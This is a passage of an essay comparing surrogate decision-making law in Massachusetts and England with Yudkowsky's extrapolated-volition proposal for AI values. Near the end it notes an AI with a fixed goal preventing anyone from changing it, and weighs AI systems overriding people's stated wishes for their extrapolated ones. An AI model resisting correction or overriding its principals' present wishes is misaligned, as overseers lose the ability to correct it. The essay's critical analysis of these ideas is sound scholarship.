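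Calling either Ada wiser also requires saying what wisdom is. Suppose researchers followed a hundred devout Witnesses through ten years of study, and thirty came to accept transfusions. The researchers could then roughly estimate how likely Ada would be to change her mind. But they could not tell whether the thirty or the seventy had become wiser without a view about the doctrine, or at least about how a sensible person weighs scripture against scholarship.

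Yudkowsky's step-by-step definition of wisdom has the advantage of starting from Ada's own standard, because evidence can show what that standard is. But she may believe that a wise woman trusts her elders over outside scholars. The first step gives her more knowledge and faster thought regardless of that belief, and the designer, rather than Ada, decided that these count as improvements.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) lets a later version of the person judge, so it doesn't have to define wisdom. It scores a course of events by her regret, meaning how strongly she would prefer a readily available alternative when she looks back from a chosen time, and rules out policies that lead to too much regret. Developers could sometimes wait and ask her. But the paper acknowledges that the result depends on the time they choose. If Ada received blood, she might be furious after a week, grateful after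 a year and ashamed after ten years.

Some parts of the idealization are easier to check than others. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, points out that CEV's "knew more" and "thought faster" presuppose accuracy and competence, which people can already test against outside facts. Developers can check whether a system is right about the risks of a transfusion, but they have no comparable facts for testing its claim about what a wiser Ada would want.

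Yudkowsky's general rule is to trust no part of such a system until it has shown that it works better than its makers do. Developers could apply the rule to short forecasts, for example by having a system predict what people will think after a month's study and then checking the prediction a month later. A good record would be some reason to believe its longer forecasts, but a weaker one the further they extend. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the final outcome and answer only yes or no.

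Yet he was certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. He thought most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A Last Judge who recoiled might have found a mistake in the extrapolation, or might be reacting as those abolitionists would have, and no one could tell which by looking at the outcome.

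## Why does the law stop short of what a wiser person would want?

Mary Moe, as the court called her, was thirty-two, mentally ill and pregnant when a Massachusetts judge had to decide whether she would choose an abortion if she had capacity. According to the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Guardianship of Mary Moe* (2012), she had been pregnant twice before. She had an abortion the first time and a son the second, and he was now in her parents' custody. She had a psychotic break between the abortion and her son's birth, and had been hospitalized many times since. At a hearing in December 2011, she said of an abortion that she "wouldn't do that" and also denied that she was pregnant.

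The state's Department of Mental Health wanted Moe's parents to have the power to consent to an abortion for her. The judge, Christina Harms, found that Moe lacked the capacity to make this decision and appointed a guardian ad litem to investigate what she would choose if she had it. Moe described herself as "very Catholic" and said she would never have an abortion. Her parents, who thought an abortion would be best for her, said she was not an active Catholic. The guardian ad litem concluded that Moe would refuse the abortion if she had capacity.

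Harms accepted these facts but called them inconclusive, and reached the opposite conclusion. She reasoned that a competent Moe "would not choose to be delusional", and so would have an abortion in order to take medication that doctors could not give her while she was pregnant. Her order allowed people to coax, bribe or trick Moe into a hospital, where staff would sedate her and perform the abortion. She also ordered the staff to sterilize Moe during the same visit.

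Anyone who imagines Moe with capacity has to remove the delusions that prevent her from deciding. Harms also gave the imagined Moe a wish to stay free of delusions afterwards, and let that wish outrank everything Moe had said about abortion. Almost anybody would have such a wish, but people with capacity often risk their health to continue a pregnancy, and a woman with a religious objection to abortion has a particular reason to. Harms had no evidence of how Moe would rank her sanity against her religion, so the ranking was Harms's own. Her premise that Moe had to choose between her medication and the pregnancy was also doubtful, because the psychiatrist had reported that medicating Moe carried a much lower risk than withdrawing the drugs.

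The Massachusetts Appeals Court treated the two orders differently and reversed the sterilization order outright. Nobody had asked for the operation, and Moe had received no notice or chance to oppose it. Justice Grainger wrote that Harms seemed to have "simply produced the requirement out of thin air." An order made that way would have been unlawful even if Moe had wanted the operation.

The court set aside the abortion order and sent the case to another judge, but it did not decide that Moe would refuse. Harms had held a hearing on Moe's capacity but not on what Moe would choose, and had made none of the findings that would have excused the omission. Grainger also reminded the next judge that the test is what Moe would decide, not what would be best, and that her consistent opposition was an important part of the evidence. He was not sure that she lacked capacity. She wrongly believed that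 she had a daughter, but only her denial of the pregnancy was relevant to this decision.

A new hearing made sense because the evidence conflicted. Moe had chosen an abortion before her psychotic break. After the break, she believed that people were staring at her and saying she had killed her baby. Her opposition could have come from her faith, from regret or from her illness, and people who had known her for years could help a judge work out which.

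### The right to make a foolish choice

The rule Grainger applied grew out of the rights of patients who can still decide for themselves. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978), doctors wanted to amputate the leg of Rosaria Candura, a seventy-seven-year-old widow with gangrene. Surgeons had already removed a toe and then part of the foot. She agreed to the amputation, withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation, agreed again when a doctor she had known for years persuaded her, and soon refused again. She said she had been unhappy since her husband died. She didn't want to burden her children or live as an invalid, doubted the operation would cure her, and did not fear death.

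Mrs. Candura's daughter asked for the power to consent on her behalf, and the trial judge granted it. He was not satisfied that Mrs. Candura had reached her decision by "a rational process after careful consideration of the medical alternatives." One psychiatrist thought her incompetent, partly because he regarded any refusal of life-saving treatment as suicidal. Another, who had got her to explain her reasons, thought her competent. Both admitted that their disagreement was really philosophical.

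The appeal judges unanimously reversed the order. They held that the law protects a patient's right to decide for herself, "whether that decision is wise or unwise," and that an irrational decision does not prove incapacity. Mrs. Candura was confused about some things, but she understood that she would probably die soon without the operation. The judges noted that nobody had questioned her competence until she withdrew her consent, and that the hospital was still willing to operate if she said yes.

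Hospitals still sometimes treat refusal as a sign of incapacity. Bowditch's *Worcester Medicine Publishes The Uncooperative Patient and the Least Restrictive Protection Approach* (2018) describes a Massachusetts hospital that sought a guardian for a patient, D.C., because of her "insistent refusal of medical care." In 2016 a judge found her demanding, difficult and obstreperous but not incapacitated. The judge did not appoint a guardian but let the hospital transfer her to a nursing facility.

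Justice Liacos, who had written *Saikewicz*, also wrote *In the Matter of Moe* (1982), in which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court extended the protection to people without capacity. This Mary Moe was a different woman, in her twenties, who functioned at the level of a four-year-old. Her mother wanted to have her sterilized. Liacos held that a probate judge could authorize the operation only after finding that the daughter would choose it if she had capacity.

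He explained that the judge is looking for her decision, which may not be the best one. Borrowing from a footnote in *Roe*, he added that the judge must respect even an "unwise or foolish decision" she would make, provided that the judge would accept, or would have to accept, the same decision from a competent person in the same circumstances. What a surrogate may do therefore depends on the rights of competent patients like Mrs. Candura. She could refuse an amputation that might have saved her life, so a judge would also have to refuse it for a patient in her position who lacked capacity but would have refused it.

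Suppose Mrs. Candura had suffered a severe stroke the day after she won her appeal, and her daughter had become her surrogate. The daughter might be right that her mother would have agreed to the amputation if she had been less unhappy and had more time to think. That would not be enough under the rule in *Moe*, which would require the daughter to show that her mother, as she was, would have changed her mind again. Her mother's habit of changing her mind would be some evidence of this.

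The rule applies whatever the judge's own opinion. *In the Matter of Moe* (1991), a Massachusetts Appeals Court case, concerned a third woman with the same pseudonym. A probate judge had refused to let her mother consent to an abortion for her, and had discounted the woman's own clear preference. Grainger later relied on this case for the principle that a ward's actual preference matters.

### What happens to unwise wishes in England

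English law also protects the unwise choices of people with capacity, but Lewison thought this protection ended when capacity did. In his 2009 case, a bank that managed the affairs of a man called P asked the court to make a will for him. The case began as if Megarry's five assumptions still applied. Lewison held that they did not, because they were based on the wording of the earlier mental health legislation, which the 2005 Act does not repeat. Under the new Act, the decision-maker considers the person's wishes but then forms "a value judgment of his own" about the person's best interests.

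In *Re S and S* (2008), Judge Marshall had given more weight to the person's wishes, saying that a wish that is not irrational, impractical or irresponsible effectively creates a presumption in its favor. If the person didn't know a fact that counted against the wish, the court could ask whether he would have changed his mind on learning it. This is close to the test Yudkowsky uses for Fred and the diamond. Lewison agreed that wishes carry great weight but preferred not to speak of a presumption. He also warned that testing a decision by what the person would have wanted could bring substituted judgment back.

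He then wrote that once somebody else has to make the decision, he could not see how that person could properly make an unwise one "merely because P would have done so." He added that such a decision would rarely if ever be in P's best interests.

If Mrs. Candura had her imagined stroke in an English hospital, her doctors could amputate as long as she had signed no advance refusal and they judged the operation best for her overall. They would have to give her earlier refusals great weight. But on Lewison's approach, a judge could accept that she would have refused and still order the operation, because the decision would no longer be hers.

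### The patient's point of view

Four years later, the UK Supreme Court decided *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), its first case under the Act. David James, a musician for more than fifty years, went into hospital in May 2012 with a minor problem and caught an infection. In December he was still on a ventilator after a stroke, a cardiac arrest and repeated infections. He could kiss his wife and seemed to enjoy watching videos on his son's phone. If he got worse, his doctors wanted to withhold three treatments, including cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which can break a patient's ribs. His family wanted treatment to continue because he had been determined to beat cancer and they believed he would feel the same way now.

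The trial judge, Peter Jackson, refused to approve the doctors' plan in advance. He accepted that James would not return to full health, but thought recovery meant regaining a quality of life that James himself would find worthwhile.

The Court of Appeal approved the plan, and two of its judges came close to attributing a wiser man's wishes to James. Sir Alan Ward said that if James's wishes were the product of fully informed thought, they would have to reflect that treatment was futile and that he would never go home. Lady Justice Arden said that if his wishes were in doubt, the court should assume that he would act as a reasonable person would, and she thought a reasonable person would refuse the treatment.

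Lady Hale, speaking for all five Supreme Court judges, rejected the idea that a patient's wishes should be judged by what a reasonable patient would think. She said the purpose of the best interests test was "to consider matters from the patient's point of view." The decision-maker must try to put himself in the patient's place and ask what the patient's attitude to the treatment is or would probably be. The doctors still won, because the patient, James, had deteriorated sharply before the Court of Appeal heard the case. He died before it reached the Supreme Court hearing.

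Lady Hale's judgment brought English law closer to substituted judgment without restoring it. She said the test remained one of best interests, and that a patient's wishes need not prevail "any more than those of a fully capable patient must prevail." A patient with capacity cannot order a doctor to treat him, so a court acting for James couldn't either. But a patient with capacity can refuse treatment, so although Lady Hale did not go that far, a judge who applied her comparison strictly would treat Ada's refusal as decisive.

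Some later judges came close to letting the patient's own wishes decide. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), Mr Justice Peter Jackson had to decide whether doctors could amputate the severely infected leg of a seventy-three-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness. The man would soon die without the operation, but he refused it and said angels had told him he was going to heaven. The judge found that he lacked capacity but held that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests. He declined to discount the man's religious beliefs just because many of them were delusional. In *Briggs v Briggs* (2016), Mr Justice Charles said that if a court can establish with sufficient certainty what a patient would have decided about life-sustaining treatment, that decision should generally prevail.

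These were decisions by single judges, so they carry less authority than Lady Hale's. But for a patient with a record as clear as Ada's, Charles's approach gives almost the same result as the American one. His approach is hard to reconcile with Lewison's remark about unwise decisions, unless overriding someone's firmly held wishes counts as a serious harm to her. If a judge does count it as one, a choice that looks medically unwise may still be in her best interests.

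### Limits that the law states openly

Judges and legislators sometimes protect people from their own bad choices, usually by openly limiting those choices. In *Candura* the judges listed four state interests that can outweigh a refusal of treatment: preserving life, preventing suicide, protecting third parties such as children, and preserving the integrity of the medical profession. They quoted a 1965 Illinois case about a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood. The court in that case said it might consider her beliefs "unwise, foolish or ridiculous", but could not force treatment on her without an overriding danger to society. If there had been such a danger, the court could have overridden her refusal while admitting that it was hers.

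The Uniform Law Commission's 2017 guardianship act sets a broader limit. A guardian must make the decision he reasonably believes the adult would make if able, unless it would unreasonably harm or endanger the adult's welfare or personal or financial interests. In that case, he decides by the adult's best interests. The reasonable-person standard applies only at this second stage. Better Chancery's *GAP Act* (2019), a guide to Mississippi's version, lists among the guardian's considerations any other factors that a reasonable person in the adult's circumstances would consider, including consequences for others.

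Suppose Walter has lived alone in an unheated cabin for thirty years and now has dementia. His guardian is sure that Walter would want to stay there through the winter. Under the harm exception, the guardian can admit this and still move him to town because Walter might freeze. Walter's sister can then respond to that concern by offering to install a heater. If the guardian claimed instead that a wiser Walter would want to live in town, she would have to argue about what a hypothetical person would want.

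The exception depends heavily on what "unreasonably" means. If Ada had a court-appointed guardian, he might argue that death is always an unreasonable harm when a transfusion could prevent it. Someone else could reply that the harm is not unreasonable when a patient has accepted the risk for her religion. They could agree about what Ada would choose and still disagree about this, and the act doesn't settle it.

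The table compares these limits with two cases in which a judge attributed the better choice to the person.

| Rule or decision | What the decision-maker assumes the person would choose | How the protection works |
|---|---|---|
| State interests in *Candura* | What she actually chose | The state's interest can outweigh her refusal |
| Harm exception in the 2017 act | The harmful option | The guardian may not carry it out |
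| Best interests, as Lewison reads the Act | Possibly an unwise option | The decision-maker judges for himself |
| Megarry's exclusion of feelings "beyond reason" | What she would choose if reasonable | The judge's standard becomes part of her choice |
| Harms's order in 2012 | The abortion | The judge's ranking becomes part of her choice |

Megarry's exclusion and Hoffmann's assumption that C would have been a decent person are exceptions to the pattern. Both cases concerned property, and a mistake in a will mainly hurts the relatives. Harms, however, used the same device to order surgery on a woman who objected.

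Judges can also protect people less openly by finding that they lack capacity. Lewison quotes the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the 2005 Act, on people with compulsive conditions such as anorexia, who may understand what will happen if they don't eat but be unable to use that knowledge to decide. There is a good case that they lack capacity. But the trial judge in *Candura* used similar language about a woman who simply disagreed with her doctors.

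### Equality with people who have capacity

None of the courts in these cases explains why the law doesn't extrapolate, because they weren't responding to Yudkowsky. Some of their reasons for respecting a patient's actual views would also count against improving those views. We have to infer other reasons from how the courts work.

Equality is the reason judges state most clearly. In the 1982 case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the state must give people without capacity the same rights and choices as everyone else. In *Guardianship of Doe*, the court repeated that they have the same right to refuse treatment and described substituted judgment as the way they exercise it. Mrs. Candura did not have to become happier or more reflective before her refusal counted. If she had lost capacity and a surrogate could act only on the wishes of an improved Mrs. Candura, she would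 have faced a standard she never had to meet while she had capacity.

Justice Nolan, who dissented in 1982, did not think this was equality. He argued that the young woman's disability, rather than the government, prevented her from choosing, and that letting a judge choose in her name did not give her a choice. His argument is strongest for someone who never had capacity. For Ada or Mrs. Candura, the surrogate can at least continue a course the patient chose herself, though Broström and Johansson would still say that following a hypothetical choice is not the same as letting her choose.

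Equality also gives a reason for some idealization. Doctors explained the operation to Mrs. Candura several times, and one of them briefly changed her mind. An unconscious patient can't hear such explanations, so a surrogate who ignored them would treat her worse than a patient who is awake. He should therefore imagine that she had heard what her doctors would have told her, much as Megarry imagined a solicitor giving advice. But a patient who is awake can listen to her doctors and still refuse, so he should not assume that they would have convinced her.

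### Evidence about the person

Courts often say how hard it is to know what a patient would want. Wachtler refused to guess in John Storar's case, and Lady Hale said that a court cannot always find out. A natural inference is that the law disregards what a wiser version of the patient would want because nobody could prove it, though no judge in the cases above says so. Some courts demand clear and convincing evidence of what the actual patient wanted, and they could hardly accept much weaker evidence about a wiser version.

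At a new hearing in Moe's case, witnesses could describe how often she went to church, what she said about abortion before she fell ill, and why she had ended her first pregnancy, and lawyers could question them. But nobody could testify about what she would want if she recovered and then thought about it for ten years. A theologian or a psychiatrist could offer an opinion, but it would mostly be about religion or mental illness in general, not about Moe.

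This reason still allows some idealization. Judge Marshall's question, whether a person would have changed his mind on learning one more fact, is sometimes easy to answer. If Moe had refused an abortion only because she thought the operation was usually fatal, telling her the true risk would probably have changed her answer, and a judge could reasonably say so. How far a court may idealize a person's judgment therefore depends on how good the evidence is.

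### The surrogate's own values

Liacos came close to stating a third reason. In the 1982 case, he asked whether the state should impose a solution on the young woman "based on external criteria" or protect her own rights and integrity, and he rejected the first option. He added in a footnote that neither the state's convenience nor the parents' interests mattered to the decision. He had good reason to be suspicious. American states had once sterilized people under eugenic laws, which the United States Supreme Court upheld in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), and the officials who ordered those operations presumably thought they were acting wisely.

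He was comparing substituted judgment with best interests, so applying his point to idealization is again an inference. Each improvement gives the surrogate another opportunity to supply his own view of what a sensible person wants, as Harms did when she ranked sanity above religion. An expert in James's case may have done something similar when he first advised against continuing even the existing treatment, because James had no prospect of functioning as a musician again. Losing that prospect might matter a great deal to a musician, but James still seemed pleased to see his family, and the trial judge gave the expert's later opinion no additional weight.

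No legal standard completely excludes the surrogate's values. Armstrong's reading of Mary Hier's resistance seemed to depend a good deal on the medical merits of each treatment, and Lewison even required decision-makers to use their own judgment. But someone who calls a decision his own has to defend it, whereas Harms could present her decision as Moe's.

### Review by others

A surrogate's mistakes matter less if somebody else can catch them. Liacos required the guardian ad litem to present every reasonable argument against sterilization, even if nobody else opposed it, and the judge to write detailed findings. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), Massachusetts courts have applied substituted judgment to sterilization, abortion, antipsychotic medication, and starting or stopping life-sustaining treatment.

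Some doctors resented the courts' involvement. Arnold Relman complained about it in an article subtitled "Judges as Physicians", published soon after *Saikewicz*. *Medical Decisionmaking for Incompetent Persons* (1987) replied that treating the question as a contest between professions misses the considerations behind that decision. The reply is fair but incomplete, and Relman could point out that patients get sicker during court proceedings. Moe was about ten weeks pregnant when a hospital test detected it, and about twenty-one weeks when Harms ordered the abortion.

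Courts explain why they want hearings and written findings, but they don't cite the need for review as a reason to avoid idealization. Still, reviewers need something to check a decision against. The appeal judges set aside Harms's orders eleven days after she made them. They could see from the record that she had held no hearing on Moe's wishes, had disagreed with the guardian ad litem and had overstated the medical report. If she had claimed only that a wiser Moe would put sanity first, they would have had nothing in the record to check that claim against.

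Most decisions for patients without capacity never reach a judge, so this reason explains less about bedside decisions. Relatives and nurses can still review a surrogate informally. If Ada's brother says that she would accept blood, a friend from her congregation can remind him that she refused it twice. The friend would find it much harder to answer a claim about what Ada would think after years of study.

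Better forecasts, more impartial surrogates or more capable reviewers would weaken the last three reasons. They would not affect the argument from equality, because a patient with capacity may refuse treatment even if everyone knows she would regret it.

### Harmon's objection

All of this assumes that substituted judgment keeps the court's values out of the decision reasonably well, which Harmon (1990) disputed in *Falling Off The Vine*. She saw the doctrine as a legal fiction, an assumption that courts adopt without believing it to be true, and objected that it lets judges present their own values as the patient's choice. More is at stake now that courts use the fiction to authorize operations than when an English judge used it to pay a rich lunatic's relatives an allowance out of the lunatic's spare income.

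*Tipping the Scales* (1999), a law-review note, lists sterilization, organ removal and aversive therapy, which uses unpleasant stimuli to discourage behavior, among the doctrine's applications. For organ removal it cites *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), in which Kentucky's highest court let surgeons take a kidney from Jerry Strunk for his brother, who was dying of kidney disease. Jerry lived in a state institution and had a mental age of about six. The court thought the operation would benefit him because he depended on his brother emotionally. Perhaps it did, but he had never been able to form a view about organ donation, and his brother's need gave the court an obvious reason to find that he would agree. Nolan, who called substituted judgment "a cruel charade" in the 1982 case, had the same worry about the young woman in that case.

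Liacos had already replied in that case. He admitted the doctrine was difficult to apply to someone who had been disabled since birth and had never expressed a preference. But he thought that discussing only her best interests would obscure whether the court was imposing its own standards or trying to carry out her rights. A judge who must ask what this woman wants and needs has to look for evidence about her, even if there is little to find.

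The 2012 case gives some support to both sides. Harms used the language of substituted judgment to order what she apparently thought was best, which is what Harmon complained about. But because the official question was what Moe would choose, Grainger could answer with Moe's words and the guardian ad litem's conclusion. If the question had been what was best for Moe, the procedural and medical mistakes would have remained, but the appeal judges would have had less reason to object that Harms had disregarded Moe's wishes.

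Harmon's objection is strongest when the patient has left no record. The court then has nothing to check its answer against, and it would be more honest to say, as Lewison does, that the judge is deciding what is best. When there is a good record, the fiction is easier to defend because other people can use it to show that the judge is wrong. *Right to Procreate*, an article prompted by Harms's order, proposes a hybrid that revises both standards. Even a hybrid would need a rule for patients like Moe, whose record was substantial but contradictory.

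## Do the law's reasons apply to an AI?

For human helpers, Yudkowsky sets roughly the same limit as the law. He writes that in everyday life a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict one another too badly and have a strong evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Nor should anyone believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, such as parents acting for their children.

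Judge Harms's order in Mary Moe's case is a good example of what he worried about. She made a doubtful guess about what a competent Moe would want and used it to order an operation that Moe opposed.

Yudkowsky did not extend the warning to AI. In his example, someone gives Fred a genie that will explain why a wish is dangerous, but will grant it anyway once Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking back. Yudkowsky doesn't think this helps Fred, and he sees little moral difference between killing a man with a genie and killing him with a bullet. He concludes that genies and humans are not alike, so "different precautions apply."

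The example shows that a warning may not be enough when a wish could be fatal. But a genie that simply refused dangerous wishes would also keep Fred alive, so the example doesn't show that the genie should do what a wiser Fred would want. Walter's guardian acts much like the refusing genie when he moves Walter out of the unheated cabin while admitting that Walter wants to stay.

### The ancient Greeks and their AI

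Yudkowsky's second argument for going further is that an AI built to serve today's values could make today's moral mistakes permanent. Arbital's example is a group of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence, who might tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. If they had noticed that people sometimes change their minds, they would want to leave room for improvement, but it is hard to say how. If they let the AI's values change at random, they would have no reason to expect the changes to be good. If they told it to adopt whatever people would think in a thousand years, the AI would influence what people came to think. Even without its influence, people might by then have tampered with their own brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss.

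The Greeks would therefore need a general description of what makes a change of values an improvement. Arbital suggests changes that come from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better, and CEV extrapolates people in these directions.

This is a strong argument against giving a superintelligence a fixed list of principles. But the law handles moral change differently, by letting judges and legislators keep revising it. Parliament passed a new test for England and Wales in 2005, which Megarry had not needed to predict in 1981. An AI that kept taking instructions from living people could follow their changing views in the same way. The Greeks would be stuck with their own values only if nobody could change the AI's goals once it was running. Yudkowsky did expect an AI that maximizes a fixed goal to prevent anyone from changing that goal. So the argument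 supports keeping an AI correctable at least as much as it supports extrapolation.

### What better prediction would change

Of the law's four reasons for stopping, lack of evidence is the one a highly capable AI would weaken most. If a future system had forecast thousands of people's opinions ten years ahead and had usually been right, a judge would have some reason to give weight to its forecast about Moe. Current language models are far from being able to do this, since they can't reliably reproduce how voters' opinions change after a deliberative poll.

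Better prediction would improve ordinary substituted judgment as well. A system that could predict what opinions Moe would hold in ten years could probably also predict what she would choose today without her delusions. The court would have good evidence of both, but would still have to decide which to follow.

It would also remove only one of the two reasons Yudkowsky gives for restraining human helpers. An AI has no evolutionary history of its own, but the people who choose its goals and training do, and they might pass on their tendency to meddle.

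### Which wiser self has authority?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the philosophical view behind many of these proposals, that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He had found the view attractive, partly because it allows people to be wrong about their own values without assuming that values exist outside them. But he doubted that it could provide an authoritative standard.

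Some of his examples look easy. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, made by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness. Denny is inclined to buy a grand piano, though he knows he could expect to save several lives by giving the $10,000 to an anti-malaria charity instead. He would donate if he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means.

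Carlsmith points out that only Alfred has made a straightforward mistake about how to get what he wants. Denny already has the facts. A perfect forecaster could predict that imagining the outcome vividly would change his mind, but someone has to decide whether the change is an improvement. If Denny spent the same hour vividly imagining the music, he might become more determined to buy the piano.

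In a harder case, a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealized self has read the book, then apparently the altruist should be an egoist. He could say that the book brainwashes its readers or that it shows them a better view of life, and after reading it he would say the second. Carlsmith asks which description is true and suspects there may be no answer.

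He also imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, which compute something the original Joe can't understand. Galaxy Joe compares the appeal of this world to that of abstract jazz, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The original Joe can see the appeal of puppies, but he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become an alien with human ancestry.

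Yudkowsky would probably put galaxy Joe at long distance and let him veto things more readily than command them. That limits the damage galaxy Joe could do but doesn't explain why he should have even a veto. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have no authority over you unless you choose to give it to them, and that you partly have to create yourself instead of trying to approximate what you would become.

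Carlsmith was writing about how a person should think about her own values, not about how an AI should treat her. The problem gets worse when somebody else chooses which version of her to trust. Ada can decide to trust the version of herself who has studied the blood doctrine for ten years, and that decision gives the version its authority. But if a developer decides this for her, the developer has supplied the standard, much as Harms did when she ranked Moe's sanity above her religion. More accurate forecasts don't solve this problem, because each forecast already assumes a choice about which improvements to make to the person.

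*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of attempts to correct errors in people's preferences. It argues that a theory that represents people only by their preferences can't specify what counts as "full information", so designers have to bring in outside judgments about what is good for people. The paper proposes richer models that record why people value things, which might distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation or outside pressure. It acknowledges that work on these models is still mostly theoretical. Designers would still have to decide what kind of reflection counts, so the models might make the choice of standard more visible without removing it.

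Yudkowsky answers that designers should choose a procedure that people with very different values could accept. He asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, and resolves to follow that advice himself. He would tell them to distrust their present selves and extrapolate the volition of everyone in the world, and he thinks they would tell him the same. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants the other's figure built into an AI, but both might agree to build in a good method of weighing evidence.

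The comparison works less well for values. Physicists mostly agree on what would show that one of them was wrong. Ada may trust her elders over outside scholars, so she could disagree with her brother about the method as well as the answer.

### Who could check the answer?

The appeal judges could reverse Harms quickly because she had left a record. Yudkowsky expected CEV to leave people much less to examine. He wanted it to help people without arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning. He guessed that doing either would hurt humanity, because people should work out their own philosophies instead of consulting an imaginary god.

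He had respectable reasons for this. He did not want anyone to treat the system as a moral authority, and said he would have no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He also thought the rules it set for the world should be few enough for people to learn, and should work in ways they could understand. But even if people understood a rule, they would not know whether the AI had correctly inferred that they would want it. A judge in Massachusetts has to write detailed findings partly so that someone who dislikes the result can look for a mistake.

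An AI could in principle make review easier than it is in court, but only if someone designed it to keep a complete record of its forecasts and the evidence for each, and to let other systems repeat the work. Otherwise, greater capability might make review harder, because people would have more trouble following the AI's reasoning.

### People who can still be asked

The argument from equality would hold even if forecasts and records were perfect, since Mrs. Candura could refuse an amputation whether or not she would later regret it. A more basic difficulty for CEV is that a surrogate decides because the patient can't, whereas most people alive today can say what they want.

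The LessWrong post *Alignment* shows how easily the two situations can be confused. It suggests telling an AI to "do what I would have wanted you to do", which could almost be an instruction to a surrogate. A commenter called this a single-person version of CEV. It could be either substituted judgment or CEV, depending on how much the AI changes about the person when it imagines what they would have wanted. But it is odd to ask what someone "would have wanted" when they are present and can answer a question.

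Yudkowsky gives a person's immediate wish some weight in her extrapolated volition, but if her future self would predictably be horrified by that wish, the future self's view may prevail. He expected the system to turn gradually into direct voting, as people became wise enough that their decisions no longer conflicted with their volitions. In law, by contrast, doctors must presume that a patient has capacity, and she doesn't have to become wise before her decision counts.

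The best reply is that it isn't useful to ask people about options they don't understand. Fred can't say how to write the code of a superintelligence. In a sense he would even fail the legal test of capacity for that decision, since he couldn't understand the relevant information without years of teaching. But English law would not treat him as lacking capacity, because it also requires that the inability result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Without that requirement, a financial adviser could take over the savings of anyone who didn't understand bonds.

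The reply is right about Fred, but it covers fewer decisions than it seems to. Ada understands what a transfusion is, and many of the changes an AI might make to people's lives would be as easy to explain. If people need extended education before they can see the point of a proposal, an AI can offer it and wait, unless the matter is urgent. That leaves proposals that nobody could explain to people as they are now. By Yudkowsky's definition these are at long distance, where he would demand the most agreement before letting an AI act. Under the reply, then, the AI has its best excuse for not asking people when its extrapolations deserve the least trust.

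People can also choose who makes decisions for them. A patient who can't weigh two treatments may still be able to appoint her grown child as her agent. Similarly, Fred could choose what kind of body should supervise an AI, how long its authority should last and how he could withdraw his consent. The comparison is imperfect, because the patient has known her child for decades and nobody knows a superintelligence that well. It still shows that people can have a say in an AI's plans without understanding them.

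### One surrogate and billions of people

Ada's brother owes a duty to Ada alone, whereas CEV combines everybody's volitions. An AI could instead extrapolate each person separately and give each what she would want, which might seem fairer. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting one. People who began with a collective system could choose to replace it with an individual one. If they began with an individual system, they could never revise the programmers' rules about how individuals affect one another, even if those rules were mistaken.

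He was also worried about infants and about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. An AI that extrapolated only an infant's own volition might find no wish to grow into a human adult, since that expectation comes from the infant's parents and genes. It might then develop the child into something else. CEV also counts everyone else's wishes for the child. This is an advantage for someone like John Storar, who had few preferences of his own.

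The disadvantage is that everyone else's wishes also help decide what happens to Ada. Yudkowsky admitted it was "a real possibility" that, if 80 per cent of humanity formed one coherent group, it would vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. A questioner said that minorities should have power over themselves, but not over him. Yudkowsky answered that this would build an individual system into the design and so make the choice for humanity.

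Thomas Cederborg objects that proposals like CEV don't give each person enough influence over what the AI wants to do to her in particular. He thinks an AI that does what a group wants need not be good for the group's members, because a group and a person are different kinds of thing. Suppose Gregg wants an AI to upload his mind to a computer and doesn't want his body kept alive. If the AI did what he wants, it would destroy every cell in his body, and nobody would conclude that it had malfunctioned. But cells have no wishes, whereas a group's volition comes from its members' wishes, and most people wish not to be harmed. So the analogy shows that a group's volition could be terrible for Ada, but not that it is likely to be.

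Cederborg's post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines who would gain disproportionate influence under several ways of combining people's wishes. One imaginary system, VarAI, starts with a perfect utility function for each person, rescales the functions to have the same variance (a measure of how widely values are spread around their average), and then maximizes their sum. This can give an advantage to people with "spiky" functions, who care intensely about a few outcomes and very little about the rest.

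Suppose, for example, that there are a hundred possible futures, and in one of them the AI punishes anyone who leaves their religion. A zealot values that future at v and all the others at 0. The variance of his function is 0.01 × 0.99 × v², so v has to be about 10.05 for the variance to equal 1. A more easygoing person values fifty of the futures at +1 and the other fifty, including the one with the punishment, at −1. Her function also has a variance of 1, but she loses only 2 if she is moved from a future she likes to the one with the punishment. The zealot's gain of 10.05 is slightly greater than the combined losses of five people like her.

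She could match him by valuing the punishment at −10.05 and being indifferent among the other ninety-nine futures. But then she would use all her influence to avoid being punished, while people whom nobody wants to punish could use theirs to get a world they like.

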